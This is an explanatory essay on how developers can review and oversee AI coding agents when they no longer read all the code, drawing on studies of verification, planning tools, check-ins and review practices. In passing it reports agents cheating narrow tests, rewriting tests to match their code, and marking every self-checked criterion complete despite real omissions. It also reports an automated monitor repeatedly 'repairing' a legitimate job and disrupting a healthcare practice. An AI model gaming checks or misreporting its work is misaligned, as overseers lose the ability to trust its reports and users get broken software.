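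*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that a proof checker can't establish whether the formal model matches the real program or whether the proven statement expresses what people want. Tolmach and Klaus's company sells verification services, so it has an interest in experts still being needed, but their examples are specific. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement. The description passed every check, but it was essentially the textbook version of the method and had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored near 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for matching the code. The Anthropic project reduced the risk of such a mismatch by working on the compiled program itself.

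In their other example, the problem is in the formal statement. Researchers took a model that translates ordinary mathematics into formal statements and gave it a deliberately false claim: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, since 3^1 is 3 and 3^2 is 9. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

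An agent could make a less obvious version of this mistake with the bookmark request. It might prove that the main page never lists a deleted bookmark, which would be true, but the proof wouldn't cover search. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about these methods but doesn't trust a system just because someone has "formally verified" it, since people mean many different things by the phrase. A short statement of what was proved is much easier to review than thousands of lines of code, but the reviewer has to notice what it leaves out.

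### Who controlled the healthcare platform

Ferris and Bonilla studied one platform on which agents both wrote and reviewed the code. They interviewed its operator twice, in June and August 2026, and compared her account with six months of project records. The platform handled scheduling and payroll for a healthcare practice and helped with note-taking.

The operator described each feature and approved or revised the proposed approach. After the agent wrote the code, the project's tests ran and a separate agent without access to the development conversation reviewed the change. The operator then tried it in a private copy of the platform, and nothing reached the live system without her explicit approval. The agents had no access to live data. For difficult decisions, she put the same question to models from several companies without showing any model the others' answers.

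Agents could propose code, findings and lessons for future sessions, but she stayed in control by choosing which lessons to keep and what went live. This is close to Osmani's idea of a person who owns each decision, except that she couldn't have read the code closely even when a change seemed risky.

The arrangement worked less well for things that only other software could report. The backup checks mentioned earlier fell short because they confirmed only that steps in making a backup had happened. Three other checks also failed:

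- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so a missing check didn't count against it.
- A monitor mistook a long but legitimate job for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

The pass-rate fault is easy to overlook. If 20 of 100 checks never start and the other 80 pass, the report shows a 100% pass rate, although only 80% of the checks passed. The mistaken repair did the most damage because the monitor had permission to act on its own results. Ferris and Bonilla recommend asking whether each check measures the outcome that matters, whether it ran, whether missing results stay visible, and how much harm a wrong result could do.

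The operator's checks were still fairly broad. When the researchers compared them with four public security references that nobody had consulted while building the checks, they covered 69 of 84 items. This doesn't establish that the platform was secure, because a check can cover a topic and still miss a problem. A study of one platform also can't show whether this way of working produces fewer defects than reading the code. It does show that a person who stops reading code has to judge the checks instead, which is hard to do from their results alone.

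### The comparison with compilers

Almost nobody reads the machine instructions that a compiler produces from a program, yet programmers rely on them. Ferris and Bonilla recall that FORTRAN, described in a 1957 paper, replaced large amounts of handwritten machine code. As people stopped checking each instruction, researchers developed other grounds for trust. They published a proof of a simple compiler's correctness in 1967 and standard test programs in 1973, followed by ways to check individual translations, a verified compiler and large-scale random testing. This work took more than fifty years, so the precedent supports replacing reading with other checks only once those checks exist.

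The comparison with compilers is weaker for the agent itself. A programming language defines what each program means, so a compiler that turns addition into subtraction is wrong, whatever the programmer had in mind. A request to let users restore deleted bookmarks has no such definition, so the agent has to decide whether deleted bookmarks belong in the export file and how long to keep them. Random testing of compilers depends on the language's definition, because if two compilers give different results for the same valid program, at least one must be wrong. The same reasoning doesn't apply to agents, since two agents may store deleted bookmarks differently and both be right.

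Osmani puts more weight on agents' inconsistency. An agent doesn't reliably give the same answer twice, so no one can certify it as they would an older code generator. That is a real obstacle, but the missing definition seems more serious, because even a perfectly repeatable agent could leave out the search page every time.

Programmers also keep and read the source code, and they can discard the compiled version and produce it again. With an agent, the request may be a sentence in an old conversation, while the generated code stays and later changes build on it. StrongDM's written specifications and scenarios are an attempt to give its software a lasting source at a higher level than the code, but they would have to be very precise to replace source code in that role.

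Some tasks do come with a nearly complete definition. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a task from another benchmark in which an agent has to write a much faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. Hidden tests compare the replacement's answers with the original's. Leaving such code unread is much more like trusting a compiler, because the original library defines the right answer. Most feature requests are less precise, and Cognition designed its own benchmark around what they leave unstated.

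### How good unread code is now

FrontierCode measures whether the maintainers of open-source projects would accept an agent's changes. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each (Lu, Pan et al., 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A solution scores zero if it breaks any requirement a maintainer would consider essential for acceptance. Otherwise it receives a weighted quality score.

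When version 2.0 came out in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Kimi K3 scored 17.7%, the lowest of the eight models that Cognition compared with the previous version. In Anthropic's November comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%.

That doesn't mean maintainers would refuse 51% of its changes. The share of solutions that passed is at least as high as the score, and could be well above it, because a solution can meet every essential requirement without earning all the available points. For example, if 60% of solutions passed and those earned 82% of the points on average, the overall score would also be about 49%. The tasks are also harder than everyday work, and Cognition sells its own coding agent.

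Version 2.0 puts extra weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent could work out from the request and the existing code. For example, if a request describes a bug in one part of a program and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. An agent that hides deleted bookmarks on the main page but not in search results isn't being thorough. Current models still have trouble with this sort of omission, and reading every line wouldn't reliably catch it because a diff doesn't show what the agent left out.

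Human-written code that passed review is also an imperfect standard. Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project had accepted in 80% of the tasks, and Cognition's audits often found subtle faults in solutions taken from those projects. An agent once found a security vulnerability in a project's own version.

Tests and automated reviews are also less reliable if an agent cheats to satisfy them, as StrongDM's agents did with narrow tests. McCarthy warns that an agent can rewrite a test in the codebase to match its code. If some models cheat more often than others, a team's choice of model affects how much it can rely on passing checks.

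Data from companies are less encouraging than the accounts from OpenAI and StrongDM. Osmani cites Faros AI data on teams adopting AI, in which incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% and the defect rate per developer rose from 9% to 54%. Teams with disciplined engineering practices fared as badly as the others. He also cites a December 2025 CodeRabbit study of 470 open-source pull requests, which found about 1.7 times as many problems in changes co-written with AI as in those written by people alone.

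CodeRabbit, like Faros, sells products for this market, and newer models have come out since. Teams that adopt AI heavily may also take on riskier work, which would raise the number of incidents whether people or AI wrote the code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of 200 applications built mainly by prompting an AI. Many handwritten applications would probably have at least one too.

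The Faros figures also don't separate code that someone read from code that nobody read. Merges without review rose in the same teams, but Osmani attributes this to reviewers who couldn't keep up, not to a decision to rely on other checks. The figures are therefore better evidence about teams that fell behind than about teams that planned to leave code unread. Lopopolo and McCarthy, whose teams did plan this, report how much they built and how they check it, but neither gives a defect or incident rate to compare with those from Faros.

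## Plans designed for closer review

If developers read less of the code, more depends on the plan. But an ordinary plan is hard to check because it states the agent's guesses about the codebase as confidently as the facts the agent has confirmed. After the developer interviews described earlier, Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, an extension for the Visual Studio Code editor that separates guesses from confirmed facts.

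### What a Waypoint plan contains

Waypoint works with existing agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It gives the agent written instructions for studying the code and saving a plan in the repository as a Markdown file. The plan has four kinds of content that ordinary plans often lack:

- **Limits:** what the change leaves out, which code and documents the agent inspected, and what it could not reach.
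- **Assumptions:** each with a label showing whether the agent saw it in the code, took it from a named outside source, will test it during the work or has no support for it. If an assumption has no support in the code, the plan must link it to a test or state what happens if it is false.
- **Decisions:** choices that are new or break with convention, with the reasons for them and the alternatives the agent rejected.
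- **Acceptance criteria:** conditions with a yes-or-no answer. The agent checks some with a command or test and leaves others, such as whether a page looks right, to a person.

Before finishing, the agent rereads its draft to find unstated assumptions. It then moves code-level detail into sections the developer can expand.

For the bookmark request, an ordinary plan might read: "Add a deletion time to each bookmark. Change the shared query so that the main page and search leave out deleted bookmarks. Add a restore button and run the tests." In Waypoint's format, the same item might look like this (both versions are invented):

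| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Not inspected | The mobile app, whose code is in another repository |
| Assumption, seen in the code | The main page gets its bookmarks from the function `listBookmarks` |
| Assumption, to be tested | Search uses the same function |
| Decision | Store a deletion time with each bookmark. Rejected: a separate table, because restoring a bookmark would mean moving its tags back too |
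| Criterion for the agent | Searching for a deleted bookmark's title returns nothing |
| Criterion for a person | The restore button is easy to find |

The guess about search looks like a fact in the ordinary plan. In the second version, a developer who knows that search works differently can correct the guess before the agent writes any code. The developer can also disagree with the decision to reject the alternative, which Claude Code's planning prompt tells the model to leave out. But the format depends on the agent identifying its own guesses. If the agent overlooks the export file, the plan will contain no assumption about it.

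The developer can attach a comment to any passage, reject an assumption or decision, edit the text, and add or remove criteria. Waypoint sends this feedback to the agent in one batch and keeps every version of the plan with its comments. It treats whatever the developer doesn't reject as accepted, because requiring a click for each item could encourage people to click without reading.

### What developers asked for

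Felder and colleagues compared Waypoint with the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. Sixteen developers, half using Claude Code and half using Codex, each planned one feature with Waypoint and another without it, and the researchers varied the order. The features were the trash folder for Karakeep and a way to arrange and pin bookmarks within a list.

Review and revision took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it, including the time the agent spent revising. Developers sent plans back 21 times in each condition, so extra rounds don't explain the difference. They did make more separate requests and comments, 83 compared with 54:

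| Subject | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, criteria or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| What the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| How to build it | 6 | 7 |
| Questions about the plan | 17 | 11 |
| More detail | 8 | 3 |
| How the plan was presented | 7 | 12 |
| How the agent was working | 2 | 8 |
| Approval of part of the plan | 8 | 0 |

Reviews took 2.2 times as long with Waypoint, so developers had more time to make requests of every kind. Requests about behaviour rose roughly in proportion to review time. Requests about verification more than tripled, while requests about presentation and how the agent worked fell. Waypoint therefore seems to have shifted developers' attention towards verification, probably in part because it shows them a list of criteria and lets them add to it.

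Of the 67 actions the researchers counted in Waypoint, 56 were comments and only two were direct edits. None of the developers used the control for rejecting an assumption or decision, although they could also object in a comment. They still rated themselves better able to judge a plan's assumptions with Waypoint (3.81 out of 5, compared with 3.13).

The study compared two complete ways of working, so it can't show how much each feature contributed. Developers can attach comments to a plan without the rest of Waypoint, for example by using Plannotator, a free tool that works with the plans existing agents write. Comparing Waypoint with Plannotator would help show whether labelled assumptions and criteria add much beyond easier commenting.

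### How closely agents followed the plans

Agents then implemented all 32 plans without supervision. They followed 31 of the 33 commitments (94%) that developers had added to Waypoint plans, compared with 11 of 18 (61%) in ordinary plans. Six of the seven failures in the ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or delivery in stages. Waypoint has the agent record a result for each criterion it can check, which probably explains much of the improvement. The two sets of commitments also differed in content, so the gap may not be entirely due to Waypoint.

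In one of Waypoint's two failures, the agent wrote the server code for restoring items but left out the interface the developer had requested. This omission would probably matter more to users than any of the seven failures in ordinary plans. In the other failure, the agent set a list's order after the page had loaded, which the plan had ruled out.

The agents' own records did not reveal these failures. The 16 Waypoint plans contained 161 criteria for the agents to check, and the agents marked all of them complete. Another 49 needed a person's judgement and remained open. The participants never saw these records or the finished code, so the study can't show whether the records help people find mistakes.

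Waypoint's implementations added more tests (7.6 on average, compared with 3.3), and 15 of 16 passed type checking, compared with 13 of 16. But every implementation passed the researchers' tests of the features, as did another 16 implementations that agents made without a plan, so those tests were too easy to show whether better plans lead to better software.

Implementation took 21.7 minutes and cost $4.15 with Waypoint, compared with 15.0 minutes and $3.29 without it. The extra 86 cents matters less than the ten extra minutes of planning, though the developer spends some of those minutes waiting. A developer who reviews 200 to 400 lines an hour can read only about 33 to 67 lines of code in ten minutes. Preventing one bad design in a large change could easily save more time than the planning adds. The extra review is harder to justify for a small bug fix, and one participant said they would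 use the faster ordinary mode.

### Greater confidence without higher comprehension scores

After using Waypoint, developers were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan by itself (3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38). Fourteen of the 16 said it made them more confident about large or risky changes. However, the two conditions did not differ significantly in developers' scores on a short comprehension quiz or in their ratings of how well they understood what the plan would change and why. When asked to compare the tools directly, though, 15 of the 16 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do.

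This could mean that a well-organised plan makes people feel informed when they aren't. The crowdworkers described earlier trusted flawed plans almost as often as sound ones, and listing assumptions and criteria could make a flawed plan look more rigorous.

Felder and colleagues offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call "justified delegation". In their view, a developer approving a plan must be able to judge its scope, assumptions and evidence, but doesn't need to understand the whole codebase. The quiz was a poor test of that ability because two of its three questions were about the structure and workings of a codebase that was new to the developers, and only one was about their own plan. With so few questions and 16 people, the quiz could also have missed a real improvement.

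The agents followed Waypoint plans more closely, which gives this interpretation some support. But the developers gave their ratings before any agent had started work, so they could not have based their confidence on that result. Willingness also rose by only half a point, and the researchers tested many ratings separately, which makes a chance finding more likely.

The study did not measure whether developers' confidence was justified, meaning high for sound plans and low for flawed ones. Researchers could test this by planting a false assumption in some plans, such as that search uses the same function as the main page. If developers using Waypoint approved those plans as readily as the sound ones, the format would be raising their confidence without improving their judgement.

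Until someone runs such a test, the study is better evidence that Waypoint helps developers get their requests carried out than that it helps them judge plans. Even approving a plan for good reasons wouldn't give a developer what Naur called the theory of the program.

### Alternating between planning and execution

With Waypoint, the agent works alone once the developer accepts the plan. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which planning and execution alternate. Its intended users are scientists exploring research questions, not programmers. The agent proposes a list of steps, and the user can edit them or take some over. The user can then run one step at a time, correct its result and change the later steps. If a change makes those steps obsolete, Cocoa replaces them with new suggestions.

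For the bookmark request, the first step might be to list every part of the application that shows bookmarks. The developer could add the export file to the list before the agent changed any code. If the list had 83 entries, the developer could reconsider the design then, or could have reserved that decision for themselves from the start.

In a laboratory study, 16 researchers used the same GPT-4o agent through Cocoa and through an ordinary chat window. They found Cocoa easier to steer (a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3), but ratings for ease of use and usefulness didn't differ significantly. With Cocoa, they spent 34% of the session just looking at results, compared with 54% with the chat, and spent more time correcting them. They still accepted most of the agent's steps as written, editing 28 of 86.

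Most participants assigned every step to the agent, including those Cocoa had reserved for them. Some said they would have kept more steps with more time. Seven participants then used Cocoa in their own research for a week and kept more of the work, especially strategic decisions and close reading. A short study may therefore underestimate how much work people want to do themselves.

The chat window had no editable plan, so the study doesn't show whether alternating works better than approving a full plan at the start. It also didn't test what participants understood. In coding, frequent stops would remove much of the convenience of leaving an agent to work, and some of Cocoa's users preferred to run all the steps without a pause. Feng and colleagues warn that approving every new step can become rubber-stamping. They suggest that a coding version could resemble two programmers working together,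 but they haven't built one.

### Keeping the plan with the code

A team can get some of these benefits with an ordinary text file. dein.fr's *Write and checkout the plan* recommends two pull requests for each feature, first one with only the plan and then one with the code. Colleagues can then discuss the design before there is any code to review. Once the team merges the plan into the repository, later developers and agents can look up why the code is the way it is. The suggested template covers alternatives, exclusions and success criteria, much as Waypoint does.

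A plan file can also help the agent. UCSB Library's workshop lesson *Planning* recommends saving a long plan and having the agent implement it in a new session, without the ideas abandoned during planning. The developer can correct the file by hand first. The lesson also suggests that developers ask whether the plan reveals gaps in their own understanding. If so, they might cancel it or rethink the approach.

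Few projects seem to keep the plans that plan modes produce. In *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) searched 36,710 GitHub projects in May 2026 and found 85 plan files in ten of them, with 66 in a single project. They looked only in folders named after Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini, so they would have missed plans stored elsewhere. Of the 85 files, 54 had a section on implementation steps, but only 21 had one on design constraints and decisions. Later readers may need those decisions most, because they can work out many of the steps from the code.

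Longer specifications are much more common. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public repositories. They also interviewed 21 practitioners and analysed discussions on Reddit. Practitioners reported that agents were more reliable but that planning and review took more effort. Implementation detail may help the agent at first, but it makes the document more likely to go out of date. Practitioners described comparing the specification with the code mainly when they finished a change, and less often later.

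An outdated plan can be worse than none because it can mislead a newcomer, as the Karakeep plan for a shared layer would. The dein.fr template has a section for lessons learned after implementation, but someone has to fill it in. Abubakar and colleagues found that only seven of the 85 plans had changed after their first commit. In its lesson for engineering teams, Anthropic suggests tracking how often the merged code still matches the plan, which would at least show a team how far to trust its old plans.

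### Plans before the work and walkthroughs after it

Some developers think close review is better spent on a walkthrough, an account written afterwards of what the agent did and what went wrong, than on a plan. An agent that is still planning has not yet changed the code, run the new tests or run into the difficult cases, so its plan is partly speculation, however certain it looks. Engineers are already used to reviewing finished work, and their comments on a walkthrough can address real problems instead of hypothetical ones.

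Horthy, whose company HumanLayer makes tools for coding agents, changed his mind about plans after relying on them. According to Heavybit's *What's Missing to Make AI Agents Mainstream?*, he had advised engineers to review a 200-line plan instead of 2,000 lines of code. In Qodo's *Closing the gap* (2026), he says his team stopped reading code for about five months, found the result terrible to work in, and rebuilt almost the whole product. His co-founder typed code by hand for about two weeks to get the foundations right.

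His new advice is "Don't read the plans. Please read the code." He argues that a 1,000-line plan produces about 1,000 lines of code, so reading the plan saves nothing, and the code may differ from it anyway. Such differences are possible with plans of any length, but his point about length applies only to very detailed ones. The median Claude Code plan described earlier had about 800 words, and the files that Abubakar and colleagues found averaged 178 lines.

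Kellogg (2026), in *Plan Mode Is A Trap*, gave the same AI coding exercise to 10 to 15 job candidates and found that those who planned longer had a longer and more complex implementation phase. He doesn't know why. Planning may have encouraged them to add features, or the candidates who planned most may have wanted to build more from the start.

A walkthrough can be wrong or incomplete, like any summary an agent writes of its own work. It also comes after the agent has already built on the design it chose.

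That last problem may matter less now that agents can redo work easily. Laughing Meme's *socialize the plan* (2026) points out that objecting to a design after someone has written the code by hand wastes their effort, whereas a team can update an agent's plan and run it again. But the new run produces a new diff, which someone may have to read from the beginning, so catching a design problem in the plan mainly saves the reviewer's time.

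Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* describes a coding tool that writes a plan before the work and a walkthrough afterwards, and lets the developer comment on both. Comparing the two can reveal problems that neither would show alone. For example, an accurate walkthrough of the Karakeep change would list new filters in 34 files. That might look normal to someone who had never seen the plan, but the developer who had asked for one shared layer would know something had gone wrong.

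Horthy still supports early review. His team now discusses a design document of about 200 lines and a two-page outline before the agent writes a detailed plan, and people read the code afterwards. The design document covers the patterns the agent found, the decisions already made and the open questions. Under the earlier process, the agent was supposed to offer design options before writing the plan, but for about half of users it skipped that step. Qodo reports that this kind of design document cuts rework on pull requests from 50% to under 5%, but doesn't explain how these figures were measured. Horthy's company also sells tools for working this way.

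## Check-ins, smaller changes and tests of understanding

Even a well-reviewed plan leaves some choices open until the agent is working, so developers who want a say in those choices need the agent to check in with them, though not at every command. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Twelve worried about losing their own understanding of the codebase, and only subtle bugs that pass review worried more of them (13). Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

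### Check-ins that adapt to the developer

Hedwig is a coding agent that uses the developer's past decisions to judge when to stop for approval. It first applies the developer's fixed rules, such as a ban on changes to the folder with the live settings. A small statistical model, separate from the language model, then scores each proposed action on 13 features. These include the size of the diff, how much other code it could affect, whether it touches security, how the developer answered similar requests, and the agent's stated confidence. In a demonstration, Hedwig silently allowed actions that scored above 0.90. It allowed those between 0.20 and 0.90 but listed them for later inspection, and it stopped for approval on those below 0.20.

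Each decision adjusts the scores. If a developer refuses three changes to a public interface, Hedwig is more likely to stop there, while five approvals in a file of minor utilities make it less likely to stop in that file. A developer who has always approved page layouts but refused database changes might see only one check-in for the bookmark request, about the new field.

No developers took part in the test. The researchers trained Hedwig on 20 invented decisions by a cautious or a permissive developer, then gave it two small tasks with 11 edits in total. Another language model judged which edits each developer would want to see. The judge chose four edits for the cautious developer. Hedwig stopped six times and caught all four, while Claude Code, with the same preferences in its instruction file, stopped twice and caught two. The judge chose none for the permissive developer, but Hedwig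 still stopped four times, while Claude Code never did. The researchers ran each condition once and left out Claude Code's permission prompts, so the test illustrates how the tools differ more than it measures the difference.

One published result is also puzzling. Increasing a feature's weight is supposed to move Hedwig towards automatic approval, but the weight for risky types of change rose after the cautious developer's decisions and fell after the permissive developer's. Either the paper misdescribes this feature or Hedwig adjusted its weight in the wrong direction.

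A more basic problem is that developers may approve changes without trusting the agent. A tired developer who approves everything would train Hedwig to stop less often, at a time when closer checking might help. Hedwig also records how carefully the developer reviews each change, which could reduce this problem if the record distinguishes reading from leaving the window open.

### When a check-in is worth the interruption

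In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat the timing of check-ins as a problem of saving time. In their preliminary study, people who found a wrong result usually looked for the step that caused it, corrected that step and had the agent redo the rest. Checking less often saves time on checks but leaves more work to redo after an error.

Suppose an agent takes 30 one-minute steps, each with a 3% chance of error. If the developer checks only at the end, the agent will have to redo about 10.6 minutes of work on average. Checking after every ten steps reduces that to about 4.5 minutes (ignoring any new errors in the redone work). The two extra checks save time overall if together they take less than six minutes. At an error rate of 1%, they would save under three minutes of rework, so agents that make fewer errors need fewer check-ins, at least for saving time.

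In a test of the method, 48 people supervised agents on general multi-step tasks, not coding. Intermediate checks cut the time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. In coding, the saving would depend on whether the developer notices the error at the check, which is less likely when defects are silent.

This calculation also leaves out the time developers need to recover from interruptions. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research by Meyer and colleagues in which developers needed 10–15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30–60 minutes during architecture or security work. Four badly timed questions could take an hour from a developer who is doing other work while the agent runs, though someone already watching the agent would lose much less.

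Natural breaks in the work seem to be better moments for an assistant to interrupt. In a five-day field study, *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) recorded 229 interventions by an AI assistant. Developers were most receptive just after committing a change, and often found interventions disruptive while concentrating on writing code. Active users fell from 18 to eight over the five days, so the later results come from people willing to keep using the assistant.

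### Making people think before they accept an answer

A check-in doesn't guarantee that anyone thinks about the question. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use Cline to write a script for Excel files. All four paid attention during planning, but two looked away while the agent worked. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script had, and only two could summarise the first one. Knowing the number of functions matters little in a small script that produces the right spreadsheet, but the same habits would leave a developer knowing little about a larger change.

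Catalan and colleagues suggest adding cognitive forcing functions to coding agents, though they haven't tested this. These are steps that make people think when they make a decision, such as a checklist or a requirement to answer before seeing the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that identified it correctly 75% of the time. Some had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to answer first and could then revise. Others saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately.

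When the AI was wrong, people identified the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, 27% if they had a forcing function, and 49% if they had no AI. Forcing functions therefore removed only part of the harm from a bad suggestion. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, they made no detectable difference.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Across the designs, people who rated trust and preference higher tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose a design by user satisfaction could therefore pick a less effective one. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from forcing on the full task, which included choosing a replacement.

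Of the three designs, making developers wait seems least promising for coding agents. They already wait for the agent, and two of the engineers using Cline spent that time looking around the room. Having developers answer first is a better fit. Before opening the diff for the bookmark request, a developer could write down which parts of the application should change. If the list includes search and the diff doesn't, the developer can see the omission.

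### Predicting and explaining generated code

So far, the evidence on predicting code comes from students working with short AI-generated programs. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) compared seven ways of getting students to engage with generated code against showing them the code with an explanation. In one, students answered questions about what the program should do next, and each correct answer revealed a line of code. In another, they stepped through the code and predicted the values of variables. The students then solved similar problems without AI.

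None of the seven techniques improved scores by a statistically significant amount among 82 students. Students who predicted the next step averaged 58% and those who just saw the code averaged 32%, but each group had only 10 or 11 people. In a second study, 42 students used improved versions of both prediction exercises as well as the plain display. Scores again did not differ reliably, although working through the code took 14 minutes with one exercise and 21 with the other, compared with eight for the plain display.

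*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) found a much larger effect from making people explain code. The 78 participants, who were students and recent bootcamp graduates with no professional React experience, had 90 minutes to build a course scheduler in React. A third worked without AI, a third could apply an AI's code freely, and a third faced an "explanation gate", where they had to explain why generated code worked before it could enter their files. Another model graded each explanation from 1 to 5. Participants who scored below 3 got guiding questions and another attempt.

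The experimenter then turned off the AI and added a fault to everyone's application. Courses appeared to save but vanished when the user refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the fault.

| Group | Score for the first version | Average building time | Repaired the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65% | 88 minutes | 18 of 26 |
| Unrestricted AI | 92% | 48 minutes | 6 of 26 |
| AI with explanation gate | 89% | 65 minutes | 16 of 26 |

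The gate added about 16 minutes and raised the repair rate from 23% to 62%, but had little effect on the quality of the first version. On average, participants passed through 6.6 gates and needed 2.4 attempts at each. At first, 72% found the gate annoying or an obstacle, but most of those who repaired the fault said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look.

However, the gate's standard question was about how the code handled "state updates", and the fault was in how the application updated its state. The gate may therefore have prepared people for this particular fault more than it improved their general understanding. Sankaranarayanan also acknowledges that slowing people down might have helped even without the explanations. Working developers know more than these novices and would usually have an agent to help with the repair.

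### Quizzes before merging

Some developers already use quizzes to test their understanding of whole changes. In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Litt (2026) describes having an AI write an explanation of each change, with five questions at the end. He doesn't send code to others until he can pass the quiz, and he follows the same rule when reviewing their code. He calls the quiz a "speed regulator" because work with AI can easily get ahead of a person's understanding. *PR Quiz*, a tool by dkamm, generates questions about a pull request and can block the merge until the reviewer passes.

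Neither reports a trial. Quizzes probably take only a few minutes per change, but what they measure depends on the questions. A quiz that only asks developers to recognise their own code would mostly test memory. For the bookmark request, a better question would be what happens to search results when someone deletes a bookmark. An AI that writes questions from the diff might miss this one, because the diff doesn't include the search page. A developer in a hurry could also have another agent answer the questions.

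### Modes that explain or leave code to write

Claude Code has two settings meant to teach the developer while the agent works. According to Anthropic's *Output styles*, the Explanatory style adds short notes on why Claude made its choices. The Learning style also leaves a few lines for the developer to write wherever there is a real design decision, such as a rule with more than one valid approach. Claude marks the place in the file, describes what to write and what to consider, then waits. For the bookmark request, it might leave the lines that decide whether the export includes deleted bookmarks.

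This asks developers to supply the reasons behind the code, which Naur considered the most important part of the work. It also means the agent can't finish overnight without them. The style is only an instruction, so Claude may leave the wrong lines for the developer to write, or none at all. It also doesn't apply to most helper agents, so they may write code without leaving any of it to the developer. Anthropic reports no test of whether either style improves understanding.

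Evidence for similar designs comes mostly from users' opinions. *Flowcode* (2026), a tool for creative coding students, leaves blanks in generated code and has no copy button. One student said that without the button, they would "read through it line by line". *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) describes a student who, without a special tool, rewrote AI-generated code and made sure they understood it before using it.

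Other tools are meant to make finished code easier to understand. In *Code Semantic Zooming* (2025), 26 people rated their understanding at 5.50 on average with CodeZoom and 3.35 with Claude Code, without reporting significantly more effort. Waypoint's users also felt better informed, but their quiz scores didn't differ significantly, so self-ratings like these are weak evidence of understanding.

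### Smaller changes

Limiting the size of a change is the simplest way to make review more manageable. Willison recommends several small pull requests over one large one, and says agents make splitting easy. He also expects developers to check the agent's description of a change before asking anyone else to read it. The Cisco study described earlier supports small changes, though its code was human-written and the sizes were not randomly assigned.

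A good split gives each piece a purpose that a reviewer can check. For the bookmark request, the first change could store the time of deletion and create one shared query that leaves out deleted bookmarks. The next could move the main page, search and export to that query, and the last could add the restore button. If the agent stops after the first piece, the developer can still change the design without much rewriting. If the agent writes everything and then splits it, the pieces are easier to read, but changing the design means rewriting more code.

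Splitting a change doesn't reduce the total amount of code, and each piece needs its own tests and review. A limit on size alone can also hide a bad design. The agent that scattered bookmark filters across 34 files could have submitted that work four files at a time. Each of the nine changes would have looked harmless, and a reviewer might never have noticed that the shared layer the developer had requested was missing.

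### Sorting changes by risk

Teams can also save attention by reading only the riskier changes closely. These might include changes to security, stored data and public interfaces, where a mistake can expose private information, destroy records or break other people's software. In Hedwig's demonstration, the developer asked for fewer interruptions on low-risk internal changes but still wanted check-ins for interfaces, database structure and security.

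Whether a team can undo a mistake matters too. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, and in more than half of the answers they wanted agents whose work is limited in scope, visible or reversible. Hedwig doesn't yet account for reversibility.

Sorting takes little effort once the rules exist, but a wrong label sends a dangerous change to the quick queue. The bookmark search could easily count as ordinary display code, but if people share their collections, a missing filter there could show others a bookmark its owner thought was gone. Rules based on which files a change touches would not catch this, because the agent never edited the search page. Beyond Hedwig's simulation, there is little direct evidence on whether sorting by risk leads reviewers of agent-written code to find more serious defects.

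### Owners, senior approval and measures

A reviewer of agent-written code may have nobody to ask about it. In a survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), reviewers explained why AI-written pull requests were harder to approve than human-written ones. Forty-seven of them, or 29.7%, mentioned gaps in ownership, accountability or communication, such as having no author who could explain or defend the code. One said there was "no author intent to appeal to".

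Requiring a named owner for every change is easy to introduce and gives the reviewer someone to ask, but it doesn't ensure that the owner understands the code. The rule would be more useful if owners had to explain each change in their own words before requesting review. This would take time, but it might show them what they don't know.

Senior approval brings in someone more likely to recognise a bad design. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, Amazon began requiring this approval for junior and mid-level engineers after a series of outages. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement and that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, though one was related to AI. Neither account gives evidence of how well such a rule works.

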